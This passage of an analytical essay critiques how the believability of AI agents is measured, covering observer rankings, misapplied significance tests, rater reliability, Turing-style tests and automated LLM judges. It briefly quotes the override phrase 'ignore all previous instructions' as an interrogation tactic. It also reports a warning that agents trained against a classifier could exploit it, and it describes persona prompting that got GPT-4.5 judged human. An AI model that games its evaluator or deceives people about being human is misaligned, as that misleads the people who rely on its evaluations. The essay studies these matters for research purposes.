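The observers in *Evolving Agents* read the agents' logs, so their judgements are less independent of the log metrics than they are meant to be. The full system's log includes the agent's own written account of its growth. On the first day, for example, Benjamin realises that a well-rounded person needs social skills as well as technical ability. An observer who reads this learns that he is growing before he has done anything differently.

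The ablated versions lacked insight and Character Growth, the components that generate much of this account. Removing them changed what the observers read and may also have changed what the agent did. The ranking can't show whether observers preferred the full version because Benjamin behaved more like a developing person or because his log contained a story of development and the other logs didn't.

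The observers' comments make the second explanation more plausible. Most said they judged whether a record came from a person or an AI mainly by language style and subtle emotional differences. If Group 2 lacked the feelings component, as the description of the ranking indicates, an observer looking for subtle emotions would find more of them in the full version, even if its personality never changed.

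Researchers could test this without building a new system. They could remove every feeling, insight and personality description from the logs, leaving only plans, actions and conversations, and have new observers rank the versions. If the full system still won by a similar margin, its advantage would have to come from visible behaviour. They could also have the ablated agent write an insight every evening that observers can read but the software never uses. If this version ranked as high as the full system, written reflections would be enough to raise an agent's ranking, even without affecting its behaviour.

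Evaluators in the *Generative Agents* study could also read the agent's memory stream. This was the same for every version of the agent, so differences in the material couldn't favour one version. It mainly gave evaluators a way to check the answers.

### Significance tests and effect sizes

Both teams used the Kruskal–Wallis test to check whether the versions differed, then the Dunn test to compare individual pairs. Both tests assume independent groups, which would require a separate set of people to judge each version. But every observer ranked all the versions, and giving one version first place rules out first place for the rest. The Friedman test is the usual choice for such data because it compares versions within each observer's ranking.

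The wrong test makes the evidence look stronger than it is. For n complete rankings of k versions without ties, the two statistics are related by

Friedman = Kruskal–Wallis × n(k − 1) / (nk − 1)

if the Kruskal–Wallis test uses the standard correction for tied ranks. Park and colleagues reported a Kruskal–Wallis statistic of 150.29 for 100 rankings of five versions. The corresponding Friedman statistic is about 120. Anything above 18.5 would give a p-value below 0.001, so the overall result is safe.

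The main result in *Evolving Agents* also looks unlikely to be due to chance. Its TrueSkill scores, converted into chances of winning, imply an average rank of about 1.4 for the full system and 2.7 to 2.8 for the ablated versions. In a Friedman analysis of n = 30 rankings of k = 4 versions, the standard error of the difference between two average ranks is √(k(k + 1)/(6n)), or 0.33. The gap between the full system and the ablated versions is about four times that standard error.

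One smaller result in *Generative Agents* is less certain. The version with plans but no reflections scored 26.88, compared with 25.64 for the version with neither. This gap is about 1.3 times its uncertainty and gives the first version only a 58 percent chance of ranking higher. Yet the Dunn test gave p below 0.001 for this pair, whereas a simple test on a 58-to-42 split among 100 evaluators would give a p-value of about 0.13.

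TrueSkill's default settings may explain part of the mismatch. They allow for a player's skill to drift from game to game, so later rankings count more than earlier ones. This makes sense for someone learning a game, but an agent's written answers don't change between rankings. Researchers using TrueSkill in such studies could set the drift to zero, or shuffle the order of the rankings many times and report the average scores.

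Both studies also reported Cohen's d, which normally divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of individual scores. They divided by the TrueSkill uncertainty σ instead. In *Evolving Agents*, the full system scored 7.46 points more than the average of the other three groups and the combined σ was 1.40, so d was 5.33.

But σ measures the uncertainty in an estimated score, not how much observers differ, and it shrinks as more people take part. Without the drift setting, four times as many observers with the same mix of opinions would roughly halve σ and double d. An ordinary d of 5.33 would mean the full system wins about 9,999 comparisons in 10,000, but the scores imply that roughly one observer in seven would prefer Group 2.

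Dividing the gap by β, the assumed variation in a single judgement, gives a more meaningful figure. The result is 1.8 (7.46 / 4.17) for *Evolving Agents* and 2.1 for the gap between the full version of *Generative Agents* and the one without a memory stream. The two effects are similar in size, although the published values of d are 5.33 and 8.16. The value of 8.16 is also puzzling, because the calculation that reproduces 5.33 gives 12.2 for the scores in *Generative Agents*.

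None of these statistics covers variation between agents or between simulations. All 30 observers in *Evolving Agents* ranked the same four records, and the three agent versions came from one character. If that character had an unusually eventful three days in the full simulation, this could have affected every observer's ranking. Adding observers would make the ranking of these four records more precise, but it would not improve the estimate of how the system usually performs. Park and colleagues did better by giving each evaluator a random agent from the town, though all 25 agents came from one simulation.

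### Who the raters are and how well they agree

Observers can disagree even when a result is statistically significant. Kendall's W measures how closely their rankings agree. It is 0 when average ranks are all equal and 1 when everyone gives the same order. For the *Generative Agents* evaluators, the reported test statistic gives a W of 150.29/499, or 0.30. The average correlation between two evaluators' rankings would therefore be only about 0.29. Some of this disagreement must come from the material, since the evaluators saw different agents and questions.

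The TrueSkill scores in *Evolving Agents* imply a W of just under 0.4, although its observers all ranked the same records. They largely agreed on first place but much less on the rest. This much agreement is enough to identify a clear favourite in a group of 30, but a panel of two or three such observers could easily produce a different order.

Dong and colleagues built PSYA, which adds lasting moods, reflection on the agent's own personality, and mind-wandering to a baseline like the agents in Smallville. They recruited raters from their own laboratory and kept the three with the most consistent ratings, all graduate students in computer science. These three scored the agents' behaviour in a job interview, a confession of love and a coffee tasting. The table shows four of the six versions.

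| Version | Natural emotions | Consistent persona | Diverse behaviour | Credible behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.65 | 3.46 | 2.73 | 4.21 |
| Baseline with mind-wandering | 3.78 | 3.50 | 3.93 | 4.27 |
| Baseline with self-reflection | 3.70 | 4.83 | 2.80 | 4.48 |
| Full PSYA | 4.41 | 4.83 | 3.89 | 4.57 |

The researchers reported a Cronbach's alpha of more than 0.7 for agreement between the raters, which they described as acceptable. But they had selected the raters for consistency, so this figure doesn't measure how well people in general would agree. If ten people scored 18 scenes completely at random, the most consistent of the 120 possible trios would have an alpha of around 0.6, by a rough calculation. The real raters were presumably not guessing, but selection alone can raise alpha considerably.

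Even without selection, an alpha of 0.7 describes the reliability of the three raters' average score. If the three are equally reliable, the correlation between two individual raters is about 0.7 / (3 − 2 × 0.7), or 0.44. Alpha is also unaffected by constant differences in strictness. If one rater always scores two points lower than another, alpha can still be perfect, even though the two disagree about whether the agent is believable.

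It is better to decide in advance who qualifies as a rater, keep everyone who passes a basic attention check, and report how much the raters agree before averaging their ratings. *AGENTHABIT* reports 63 percent agreement between pairs of people, which helps readers judge how far to trust a single label, even though it looks less impressive than a high alpha.

Raters should also resemble the people the agents are meant for. Togelius and colleagues ask "believable for whom", which matters because laboratory members know how agents tend to fail and may recognise their own group's system. *Evolving Agents* is for designers, but its ranking came from young graduates in various fields. The researchers also ran a workshop with nine designers, who read the logs for 30 minutes and rated how inspiring the agents were. Their ratings are relevant to the system's purpose, but an agent can inspire a designer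 without being believable.

### Separate questions for separate claims

The PSYA study's strength is that its raters scored different qualities separately. Adding mind-wandering raised the score for diverse behaviour by 1.20 points but the score for credible behaviour by only 0.06. Because there were only three selected raters, the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the pattern supports the suspicion that an agent can become more varied without becoming more believable. A single question about human-like growth, as in *Evolving Agents*, would have hidden this difference.

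Even so, the instructions for PSYA's raters would not suit agents that are meant to change. Dong and colleagues' example of an inconsistent persona is an introverted agent that actively talks to a stranger. By that standard, Benjamin would lose points for becoming more sociable. Raters of agents that are meant to change would need to judge whether new behaviour follows from what has happened to the character, not whether it matches the starting description.

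Perceivable change is easier to test than believability because there is a right answer. Researchers could show observers two of Benjamin's days, without dates or personality descriptions, and ask which came later. Someone who sees no development would be right half the time. If 30 observers each judged one pair, and each pair came from a different agent or simulation, 21 or more correct answers would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. Researchers could test differences between agents in the same way, by asking observers whether a day with the names removed belongs to Isabella, Benjamin or Sophia. Guessing would be right one time in three. Observers could pass either test without finding the agents lifelike, so a separate rating could cover believability.

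Researchers could also avoid mentioning change to observers. One group would rate how outgoing Benjamin seems on day 1, and another would rate him on day 7, with neither group knowing about the other. The researchers would then calculate the difference. *Stable Personas* used a related approach to collect the observer ratings that revealed fading personas.

Keeping the groups apart prevents observers from reporting growth just because they expect it, but it requires many more observers. In the coaching trial by Stieger and colleagues, observers reported an increase of d = 0.35. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change that large in a single agent, researchers would need about 130 observers in each group, more than eight times as many in total as took part in *Evolving Agents*.

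## Why observers can rank real people below simulated ones

The observers in *Evolving Agents* ranked the real person last. That person's record had a TrueSkill score of 21.16, far below the full system and slightly below the two ablated versions. The observers clearly preferred the full system to the person. The differences between the person and the ablated versions weren't significant, so the observers may have had no preference between the person and agents with fixed personalities.

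In *Generative Agents*, crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, wrote the human answers to the interview questions. Their answers scored 22.95, below the full agents and two of the three ablated versions. Only the agents without any memories scored lower, and that difference wasn't significant.

With TrueSkill's default settings, the scores imply these chances that a further observer would prefer an agent to the human condition:

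| Study and version | Chance of ranking above the human condition |
|---|---|
| *Evolving Agents*, full | 92% |
| Group 2 (no feelings, insight or Character Growth) | 63% |
| Group 3 (simpler description as well) | 62% |
| *Generative Agents*, full | 88% |
| No reflections | 74% |
| No reflections or plans | 67% |
| No memory stream | 39% |

Agents can't resemble people more than people in general do, so something besides resemblance must have influenced these rankings.

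### Other tests that people lost

BotPrize, a competition that started in 2008, tested whether programs could pass for human players in the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004. From 2010, players carried a "judging gun" that they used to tag opponents as human or bot. A player's humanness rating was the percentage of tags received that were "human". In 2012, two bots passed 50 percent for the first time, MirrorBot with 52.2 and UT² with 51.9. The four human players averaged 41.4 percent, according to New Atlas' *More human than human*.

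The bots' ratings are based on very few judgements. *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, reports 27 for UT², which they built, and 23 for MirrorBot. The ratings correspond to 14 out of 27 and 12 out of 23, so one different verdict would have put either bot below 50 percent. The human average also combines widely varying scores. The best human scored 53.3 percent, ahead of both bots, and another scored above 50, so the remaining two averaged only about 30.

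The evidence from conversation is stronger. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) analysed 1,023 games in which an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then chose which was human. When GPT-4.5 was prompted to play a persona, interrogators chose it in 73 percent of its games (69 percent among students and 76 percent among Prolific participants), compared with 36 percent without the persona. The same persona raised Llama 3.1's rate from 38 to 56 percent. Interrogators chose ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 percent of its games.

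People have done better in other tests, though against older models. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an experiment in which judges thought GPT-4, with its best prompt, was human in 49.7 percent of games, compared with 66 percent for real people. The result depends on the system, the people and the question, so each case where people rank lower needs its own explanation.

### The people in the comparison

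*Evolving Agents* used the record of one person, whom Li and colleagues describe as having a stable mood and a rather mundane life. Another person's three days might have included a quarrel or a new friend, and could have ranked higher. The spread of scores in BotPrize suggests how much the choice of person matters. If the 2012 competition had used only one player as its human baseline, the figure could have been 53 percent or around 30 percent, depending on the player.

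The crowdworkers in *Generative Agents* had a different disadvantage, because they were describing an agent's life instead of their own and knew it only from the replay and the memory stream. Their answers therefore show how well a stranger can impersonate a software character. Park and colleagues checked one answer from each worker for coherent sentences and the right voice, and other workers redid four of the 25 sets. The agents had software that searched their memories for every question, and evaluators could check the answers against those memories. Park and colleagues say they wanted a baseline for basic competence, not for the best that people can do.

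The scores are consistent with this disadvantage. Agents with access to their observations, but not to reflections or plans, had a 67 percent chance of ranking above the workers, compared with 39 percent for agents with no memories. The same language model wrote both sets of answers, so the difference came from the information the model had about the agent's life. Workers who missed or forgot parts of that life may have ranked lower for the same reason. A stronger baseline would use professional writers with unlimited time to study the memory stream.

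Some human players have had a reason to look artificial. In the 2010 BotPrize, a shot from the judging gun killed the target if the judgment was correct and the judge if it was wrong, so a person who looked like a bot could trick opponents into a fatal mistake. Togelius and colleagues report that one human player adopted a strategy for winning this part of the game and was judged less human than every bot.

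### Fluent text and eventful lives

The full Evolving Agents system's much larger advantage over the real person more likely came from the feelings and the story of growth in its log than from fluent prose alone. Language models write fluently and readily supply feelings and motives, which observers might prefer. The ablated versions provide a rough test of this, because a language model wrote their logs too, and their advantage over the person was small and not significant.

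The persona's success in Jones and Bergen's experiment is even harder to reconcile with a general preference for fluent text. The persona was a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games. The prompt told the model to use some slang, leave out the full stop at the end of sentences, keep most replies under five words and not pretend to know much about the world. These instructions made GPT-4.5's writing plainer and less informative, and its success rate doubled.

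Fluency may still help in a log, where readers expect complete sentences. The evaluation in *Evolving Agents* doesn't describe how the person's days were written up, or whether the text included feelings and reflections like the full system's. To separate style from content, an editor could rewrite the person's record and the agent's log in each other's style without changing any events. One group of observers would then rank the original pair, and another group would rank the rewritten pair. If the person ranked higher only in the rewritten pair, the original ranking would mostly reflect the writing.

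### What observers expect a human to be like

Interrogators often chose ELIZA as the human because it didn't fit their idea of an AI. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." Another, who was 87 percent confident, decided that one witness had "human vibes" and the other "human imitation vibes", but got them the wrong way round. Jones and Bergen found that the most common reasons concerned language style (27 percent) and the flow of the conversation (23 percent). Verdicts tended to be more accurate when interrogators cited less common reasons, such as how directly a witness handled questions or a gap in its knowledge.

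A developer can design a system to match these expectations. Jones and Bergen tried five prompts and seven language models in an exploratory study and kept the combinations that performed best. The human witnesses were students and Prolific participants who had signed up. The test fairly measured whether a machine can pass for a person, but only the machine had been selected for its effect on judges.

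BotPrize developers did much the same by hand. UT² shot less accurately when it moved fast or was far from its target, because perfect aim looks inhuman. It also pretended to take part in the judging. MirrorBot recorded the movements, jumps and weapon choices of peaceful opponents and copied them after a short delay. Polceanu, Mora and colleagues write in *The Believability Gene in Virtual Bots* that the bot could "borrow" the humanness of real players.

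In *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation*, Zuniga, Milani and colleagues (2022) analysed the cues people cite when judging movement, using hundreds of crowdsourced assessments of characters finding their way through a 3D game. They focused on an AI agent that judges couldn't reliably tell from a person on video. A follow-up, *Navigates Like Me* by Milani, Juliani and colleagues, introduced another agent that passed such a test and analysed the judges' justifications in more depth. Both papers treat these reasons as guidance for building more human-like agents, which makes sense if the goal is to convince observers. But if judges can't tell the agent from the person, their reasons, taken together, can't be a reliable guide to the difference and mainly show what people believe human movement looks like.

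Expectations probably mattered in *Evolving Agents* too, since observers relied on style and emotion. But many found all four records quite human-like and couldn't clearly tell which one was real. A future study could ask observers beforehand how much they expect a person's mood and habits to vary over three days. If those who expected more variation ranked the real person lower, that would be direct evidence of a stereotype.

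### Growth that real people don't show

For *Evolving Agents*, the best-supported explanation is that the question asked about growth. Observers said afterwards that the real person had seemed too stable. They were right about the stability, because even volunteers who work on a trait for months change very little in three days.

Li and colleagues told observers to give little weight to time, so a record without visible growth was likely to rank low. The researchers acknowledge that comparing growth over such a short period may be a flaw in the design.

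The flaw exposes a conflict within the hypotheses, which require change to be both perceivable and believable. If "believable" means "like a real person", an agent can hardly meet both requirements within three days, because real people change too slowly for observers to notice in that time. A developer who used this ranking to improve the agents would be rewarded for making them less realistic.

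One solution is to treat simulated time as compressed. Li and colleagues describe their simulation as a highly abstract version of human personality development and say observers must detach themselves from the normal sense of time. A simulated day could then stand for weeks or months. If so, the human record should be compressed too. Researchers could take three diary entries written several months apart by someone who had started university or moved abroad, remove the dates, and compare them with three days of an agent's log. They would need several such people, since a single person could again be unusually steady.

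A simpler experiment would reuse the existing records but ask two groups of observers different questions. One group would rank the growth, as before, and the other would pick the record that came from a real person. If the second group favored the real person's record much more than the first did, the question about growth would explain most of the original result. It couldn't explain the results of the other three studies, which didn't ask about growth.

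### Taking part or watching

Observers' verdicts can also depend on whether they are playing. Togelius and colleagues expected spectators to judge more accurately than players, arguing that the game distracts players and that judging changes how they play.

Hiding the purpose of a test doesn't easily solve this problem. In an experiment reported in *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games*, 16 engineering students played against bots and one another, then filled in a questionnaire that mixed questions about the opponent with questions about the music and the map. Eleven students still worked out the purpose, and five said they had changed how they played.

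The 2014 BotPrize used both kinds of judgement. Players tagged opponents during matches, and online spectators voted on short clips afterwards.

| Average humanness rating | Four human players | Six bots | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From players | 16.6% | 12.8% | 3.8 points |
| From spectators | 68.0% | 63.6% | 4.4 points |

Spectators rated both people and bots as far more human than players did, but were barely better at telling them apart. Players gave their highest rating to MirrorBot, while spectators gave theirs to a human. This difference could be due to chance, because the published fractions suggest only about 15 to 23 spectator votes per player. Polceanu and colleagues also found that everyone, including the human players, looked more like a bot on a low-gravity map, where players spent most of their time gliding through the air. How human a player looks therefore depends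 partly on the setting.

Observers who take part in a conversation have a clear advantage because they can test the other side. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, but they were most accurate when they said something strange or tried to override the program's instructions with a message such as "ignore all previous instructions". Users of the Evolving Agents platform can chat with the agents, but the observers in the study only read finished logs, so they couldn't try either tactic. Letting them question both Benjamin and the real person would be a harder test of believability. It would also test the language model's skill at conversation, which matters less if the agents are meant to be watched.

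### Do experts judge better?

The evidence that experienced judges do better is mixed. In another experiment in *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games*, 60 members of the French AI research community each played against three bots and one human. The humans outscored all the bots. The ten best judges identified all four opponents correctly, while the ten worst were wrong at least three times. The best judges tended to play shooting and action games and to play every day, but the overall link between playing frequency and judging accuracy wasn't statistically significant.

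Four verdicts are too few to identify an expert. If each verdict counted as plus or minus one, the published scores correspond to an accuracy of about 65 percent. Among 60 judges who were all that accurate, about 11 would get all four verdicts right by chance, and about eight would get at least three wrong. The actual numbers are so close to these that the "best" and "worst" judges may hardly have differed in ability. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge about language models nor frequent chatbot use had a consistent effect on accuracy in their two groups of participants.

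### Yes or no, rankings and running ratings

When observers judge whether a single player is human, real people can score poorly and still rank first. In a 2010 competition by Togelius and colleagues, 60 spectators watched short recordings of Super Mario Bros and voted on who was in control. The human player got 22 votes for "human", 32 for "computer" and 6 for "not decided", while the best bot got 17, 30 and 13. Most spectators thought the human player was a computer, but no bot got more "human" votes. No human reached 50 percent in the 2014 BotPrize either, which led Polceanu and colleagues to argue that humanness should be measured relative to other players rather than against a fixed threshold.

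A relative score, such as a TrueSkill score, depends on the opponents. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators correctly chose the person 77 percent of the time against ELIZA but only 27 percent of the time against GPT-4.5 with a persona, although the people came from the same groups in both cases. The real person in *Evolving Agents* might have ranked first against three weaker systems.

The format of the test can also affect the outcome. In *Studying Believability Assessment in Racing Games*, Pacheco, Tokarchuk and Perez-Liebana (2018) had judges watch recordings of two racing games. Replacing yes-or-no answers with rankings and varying other features of the test changed the results for both humans and bots.

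All these formats give one verdict on a whole performance, without showing what caused that verdict. In *Discrete versus Ordinal Time-Continuous Believability Assessment*, Pacheco, Melhart and colleagues collected ratings moment by moment instead. Participants played two one-minute rounds of a chase game, each against a computer opponent that behaved differently. After each round, they rated the opponent's believability while watching a replay. One group marked moments as believable or not, and the other moved a rating up and down without fixed limits. At the end, everyone chose which opponent was more believable.

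The difference between the two opponents' ratings correlated with the final choice at 0.69 in the first group and 0.07 in the second. This favours the simpler method, but only 27 of the 89 people who tried the game provided usable data, 16 in the first group and 11 in the second. With 11 people, even a true correlation of 0.5 would often go undetected. Participants also tended to choose the second opponent, possibly because they remembered it better.

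Running ratings would be particularly useful for agent logs. Observers could mark each entry in Benjamin's log and in the real person's record as believable or not. If Benjamin gained most of his advantage from his evening insights, the ranking would depend more on what the agent wrote about its growth than on what it did. If the person lost marks during long stretches of routine, observers would be penalising the record for showing an ordinary, uneventful life.

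### When the impression is the goal

For a game or a story, a low score for real people does not necessarily discredit the measure. Writers routinely leave out the dull parts of a life, and a designer has succeeded if players find an invented student more convincing than a transcript of a real student's week. Designers can still use the ranking to see which version of an agent makes the better impression.

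This defence works only when the impression is what the designer needs. Togelius and colleagues found no clear evidence that human-like characters make games more appealing, so a believability score can't replace asking players whether they enjoyed the game.

It is weaker still for *Evolving Agents*, which is meant to help designers understand possible users. Suppose a team is planning a social app for shy students and watches Benjamin become more outgoing within days. The team might get good ideas for features from the log, but it would be a poor basis for predicting how soon real students would start using those features. Li and colleagues recommend using the agents only to generate ideas early in design, then studying real people.

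## Automated judges and their agreement with people

The 30 observers in *Evolving Agents* each spent about an hour reading logs, and a developer who changes the system would have to recruit people again. A program that predicted their verdicts would save most of that work. Researchers have tried classifiers trained to distinguish human behaviour from bot behaviour, LLM judges, and fixed sets of questions about a character. These methods can replace observers only to the extent that their scores match the observers' own.

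### What a fair comparison needs

Testing a metric against people requires many systems, or many versions of one agent, each with a human score and a machine score taken from the same records. With only two systems, a metric that ranks at random will match the observers' ranking half the time. With four, it will match their full ranking one time in 24. With ten, a rank correlation above about 0.65 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

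Some of the systems should also be close in quality. Almost any measure can separate a broken agent from a good one, and a high correlation may reflect only that.

*Evolving Agents* falls far short of these conditions. Only the full system and one ablated version have scores from both observers and logs, and it's unclear whether the ablated version was the same in both evaluations. Plan variety rose most for Isabella, but this can't be checked against observers' judgments because they rated the three agents together and ranked versions of only one. Although both kinds of evidence favour the full system, neither validates the other.

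Li and colleagues could easily have computed plan variety for the other two groups that observers ranked, the simpler ablated version and the real person. Observers hardly distinguished the two ablated versions, so a large difference in variety between them would have been evidence against the metric. The result for the real person would have been harder to interpret. Someone with a steady routine would probably score low on variety, and observers ranked the real person last. The metric would then have agreed with the observers, but only because both favor visible change.

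### Classifiers that tell people from bots

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) made a proper comparison, though for movement instead of language. Human players and two AI agents crossed a large 3D game map to reach a target. The "symbolic" agent received only data such as its position and the direction of the target. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image, which the researchers expected to make it move more like a person. Sixty people watched pairs of videos and chose the one in each pair that seemed more likely to show a human. They picked the real player in 84 percent of the comparisons with the hybrid agent and 77 percent of those with the symbolic one.

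The researchers trained six classifiers on recordings from other players and earlier agents. They labelled each recording with its true source, human or agent, because collecting human verdicts for all of them would have cost too much. They then compared the classifiers' verdicts with those of the majority of judges on 12 human-agent pairs and 8 agent-agent pairs. The rank correlations in the table show whether a classifier was most confident about the pairs on which people agreed most.

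| What the classifier received | Matches majority, human and agent | Rank correlation | Matches majority, two agents | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, one at a time | 85% | 0.36 | 48% | −0.24 |
| Positions, in sequence | 85% | 0.17 | 40% | −0.25 |
| Video frames, one at a time | 63% | −0.04 | 23% | −0.17 |
| Video frames, in sequence | 77% | 0.22 | 43% | −0.06 |
| Path drawn from above | 58% | 0.22 | 53% | −0.09 |
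| Whole video condensed into one image | 72% | −0.01 | 48% | −0.10 |

In all 12 pairs that included a human, most people identified the human correctly, so the 85 percent measures both agreement with people and accuracy. When both videos show agents, human opinion is the only standard, and no classifier clearly matched it more often than chance, though eight pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Developers usually need this second comparison, because they want to know whether a new version of an agent seems more human than the last one.

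Human judgments also varied with context. Judges preferred the hybrid agent to the symbolic one 78 percent of the time in one survey and 62 percent in the other. The surveys differed in which agent appeared next to the human players in the remaining pairs, and Devlin and colleagues suspect that this difference influenced the judges. If so, the human judgments a classifier is meant to match depend partly on which other agents the judges see.

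The most accurate classifiers used only coordinates, which the human judges never saw. The classifiers reached the same verdicts from different information, so they might not agree with people about a new kind of agent. Devlin and colleagues also advise against rewarding agents for a high classifier score during training, because the agents could learn to exploit the classifier's weaknesses.

Training a classifier this way on simulation logs would push it to rank the real person first, which the observers in *Evolving Agents* did not do. It could therefore be very good at identifying people but very poor at predicting observers' judgments.

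### GPT-4 as a rater

An LLM judge can work from instructions alone, without training recordings. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) ran an early, detailed test of one in *SOTOPIA*, an environment where two characters with private goals talk for up to 20 turns. For example, one might want to buy a chair for $80 while the other wants to sell it for $90. Language models played most of the characters and people played the rest. Crowdworkers and GPT-4 rated the same 200 conversations on seven dimensions, using the same instructions. The table gives the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human scores for six of the dimensions.

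| Dimension | Characters played by models | Characters played by people |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial benefit | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| **Believability** | **0.45** | **0.27** |
| Gaining knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Keeping secrets | 0.22 | – |

Readers can usually tell from the text of a conversation whether the buyer got the chair for $80, but believability depends much more on who is reading. The automated judge's believability scores correlate with human ratings at only 0.45 when models are being rated and 0.27 when people are, so the two sets of scores share about 20 percent and 7 percent of their variation.

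Part of the problem may be that GPT-4 gave nearly every player a high score. Its average believability rating was 9.28 out of 10 for characters played by GPT-4 itself, 9.15 for GPT-3.5's and 8.10 for Llama 2's. Only MPT, the weakest model, scored much lower, at 6.17. On a harder set of scenarios, human players averaged 9.10 to 9.15 and GPT-4 averaged 9.25. Some of the correlation of 0.45 could therefore come from telling MPT apart from the other models, much as the navigation classifiers could separate people from agents but not one agent from another. The crowdworkers agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.503), which limits how well any judge could match them.

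These results are for a 2023 model, and current judge models understand text far better. They may still be better at judging outcomes than impressions, so high average agreement with people across several dimensions isn't enough reason to trust a judge's believability score.

The human ratings also have a weakness. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) and *Sotopia-RL* (2025), two later projects that train agents for this environment, reproduce the guidance for people who rate believability. Raters are instructed to check whether agents confuse their identities or repeat others without good reason, to lower the score for repetition (though not all the way to 1 for a single case), and not to rely heavily on logical soundness. This guidance helps raters agree, but it also focuses their attention on typical chatbot faults. An LLM judge with the same checklist could match their ratings closely without predicting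 what an ordinary reader would find believable. Researchers could test this by asking a second group of raters a single plain question about the same conversations.

### Recognising who is speaking

A judge must be able to match behaviour to the right character to tell whether an agent acts in character. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with exchanges from novels, Chinese screenplays and a video series in which experts explain a subject to people of different ages. The model reads a remark by a known character and a reply, then chooses who replied from four or five candidates with similar profiles.

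Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models with 68.8 percent, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 64.8 percent. GPT-4o, then a common choice of judge, got 40.9 percent. Twenty students got 90.8 percent.

In one failure, Gemini misidentified who was replying to Harry Potter. Harry's remark is printed with a thought in which he wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the reply tells him he's getting obsessed with Malfoy. Gemini gave Hermione a probability of 75 percent and Ron 10 percent because the reply's measured tone fitted Hermione's profile better. It missed the clear evidence in Harry's thought that he was talking to Ron.

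The scores of 68.8 and 90.8 percent aren't directly comparable, because the students answered only 50 questions, all of which DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong, while the models answered all 28,565. Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes the students' result more impressive, and it does show that people can easily answer many questions that a strong model gets wrong. But the full set is also unusually hard for models, because the researchers had removed every exchange where another model, Qwen-max, gave the right answer a probability above 50 percent, so the gap could be much smaller on ordinary dialogue.

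The answer key has errors too. In an example from *A Storm of Swords*, the key lists Tywin Lannister as the speaker, but the researchers concluded that it must be his son Tyrion. A wrong key makes a correct model look confidently wrong, so such cases should be especially common among the students' 50 questions. But the students matched the key 90.8 percent of the time, so wrong keys probably explain only a small part of the models' errors.

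Scores rose quickly with each generation, from 33.4 percent for GPT-3.5 to 68.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so judges built on late-2026 models may well do better. A simulation log also names the speaker, so the judge doesn't need to identify them. But fine-tuning models for role-play did not improve their accuracy as judges and sometimes reduced it, and that finding does carry over to simulations.

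### A judge that joins the simulation

A log may not contain the behaviour a judge needs to assess. If nobody insults an agent all week, its log can't show how it handles an insult. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) at the game company KRAFTON let the judge create the situation. The judge plays a member of a simulated family, speaks and acts like any other character, and observes how the agent responds.

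The researchers wrote 32 criteria, such as whether a character who is asked for a coffee brings it or gives a reason for refusing. Just saying yes does not meet this criterion. A separate check blocks questions that give away the answer. For example, to test how a parent handles danger, the judge may mention that a child is reaching for a big knife, but may not warn the child.

They compared this judge with two others that used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the same scoring rules but could read only finished logs. One read the log in a single pass, and the other could search it. People's pass-or-fail labels served as the standard.

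| Judge | Reached a verdict | Matched the human label | Recognised human-labelled passes | Recognised human-labelled failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the log once | 56% | 33% | 64% | 8% |
| Searches the log | 54% | 40% | 51% | 32% |
| Joins the simulation | 92% | 70% | 82% | 60% |

The judge that joined in owes most of its advantage to finding evidence. All three judges were scored against the same human labels, and an answer of "insufficient" counted as wrong even if the log never contained the relevant situation. People gave a pass or fail in 258 of the 288 evaluations. These figures suggest that the judge that searched the log matched people in roughly 67 to 83 percent of the cases where it reached a verdict, compared with 70 to 77 percent for the judge that joined in. The ranges allow for verdicts on cases without a human label. The judge that searched the log was apparently about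 as good at judging the evidence it found, but it found much less.

For comparison with the 70 percent, a judge that always answered "fail" would score 56 percent, because people labelled 144 of the 258 cases as failures. Ryu and colleagues don't state how many people supplied the labels, so it is unclear how often two people would have agreed with each other.

The breakdown by topic is less encouraging for evaluating agents whose personalities change. The judge matched people in 96 percent of the cases about conflict but only 33 percent of those about memory and continuity, where it had to connect behaviour with events much earlier in the simulation. Judging whether Benjamin's new sociability follows from his week requires the same kind of connection.

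An active judge also interferes with what it measures. If the judge insults an agent, the agent may store the insult, reflect on it and rewrite its personality that night. Developers could avoid this by copying the simulation and running the test only in the copy.

### Simulated friends and colleagues

In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) adapted a method from psychology in which acquaintances rate a person's traits. They created 100 agents with GPT-4o and set each Big Five trait to a level from 1 to 6. Every agent then talked with 15 observer agents, which played friends, relatives and colleagues and weren't given the settings. After five conversations, each observer filled in a 50-item questionnaire about the agent, and the agent answered the same questions about itself.

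The agents' self-reports followed their personality settings almost perfectly, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.97. The correlations for the observers' averaged ratings were lower, at 0.84 to 0.86 for four traits and 0.55 for openness, but they might be more informative. For example, an agent called Ethan was set to the lowest level of agreeableness and rated himself 1.7 out of 5, but the observers gave him 3.0. In one conversation, his mentor asks how to divide up a project's resources. Ethan proposes sharing them evenly, apologises for not being more help and accepts the mentor's suggestion to check in with the team. He is unadventurous but hardly disagreeable, so the observers' rating was closer to his behaviour than his self-report, which matched his prompt.

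On average, observers rated the agents 0.91 points higher on agreeableness than the agents rated themselves, which fits the evidence that it is hard to keep language models unpleasant.

To check the observers against people, Huang and Hadfi had 16 participants each read five of an agent's conversations and fill in the same questionnaire.

| Trait | Human and self-report | Human and simulated observers |
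|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.25 | 0.48 |
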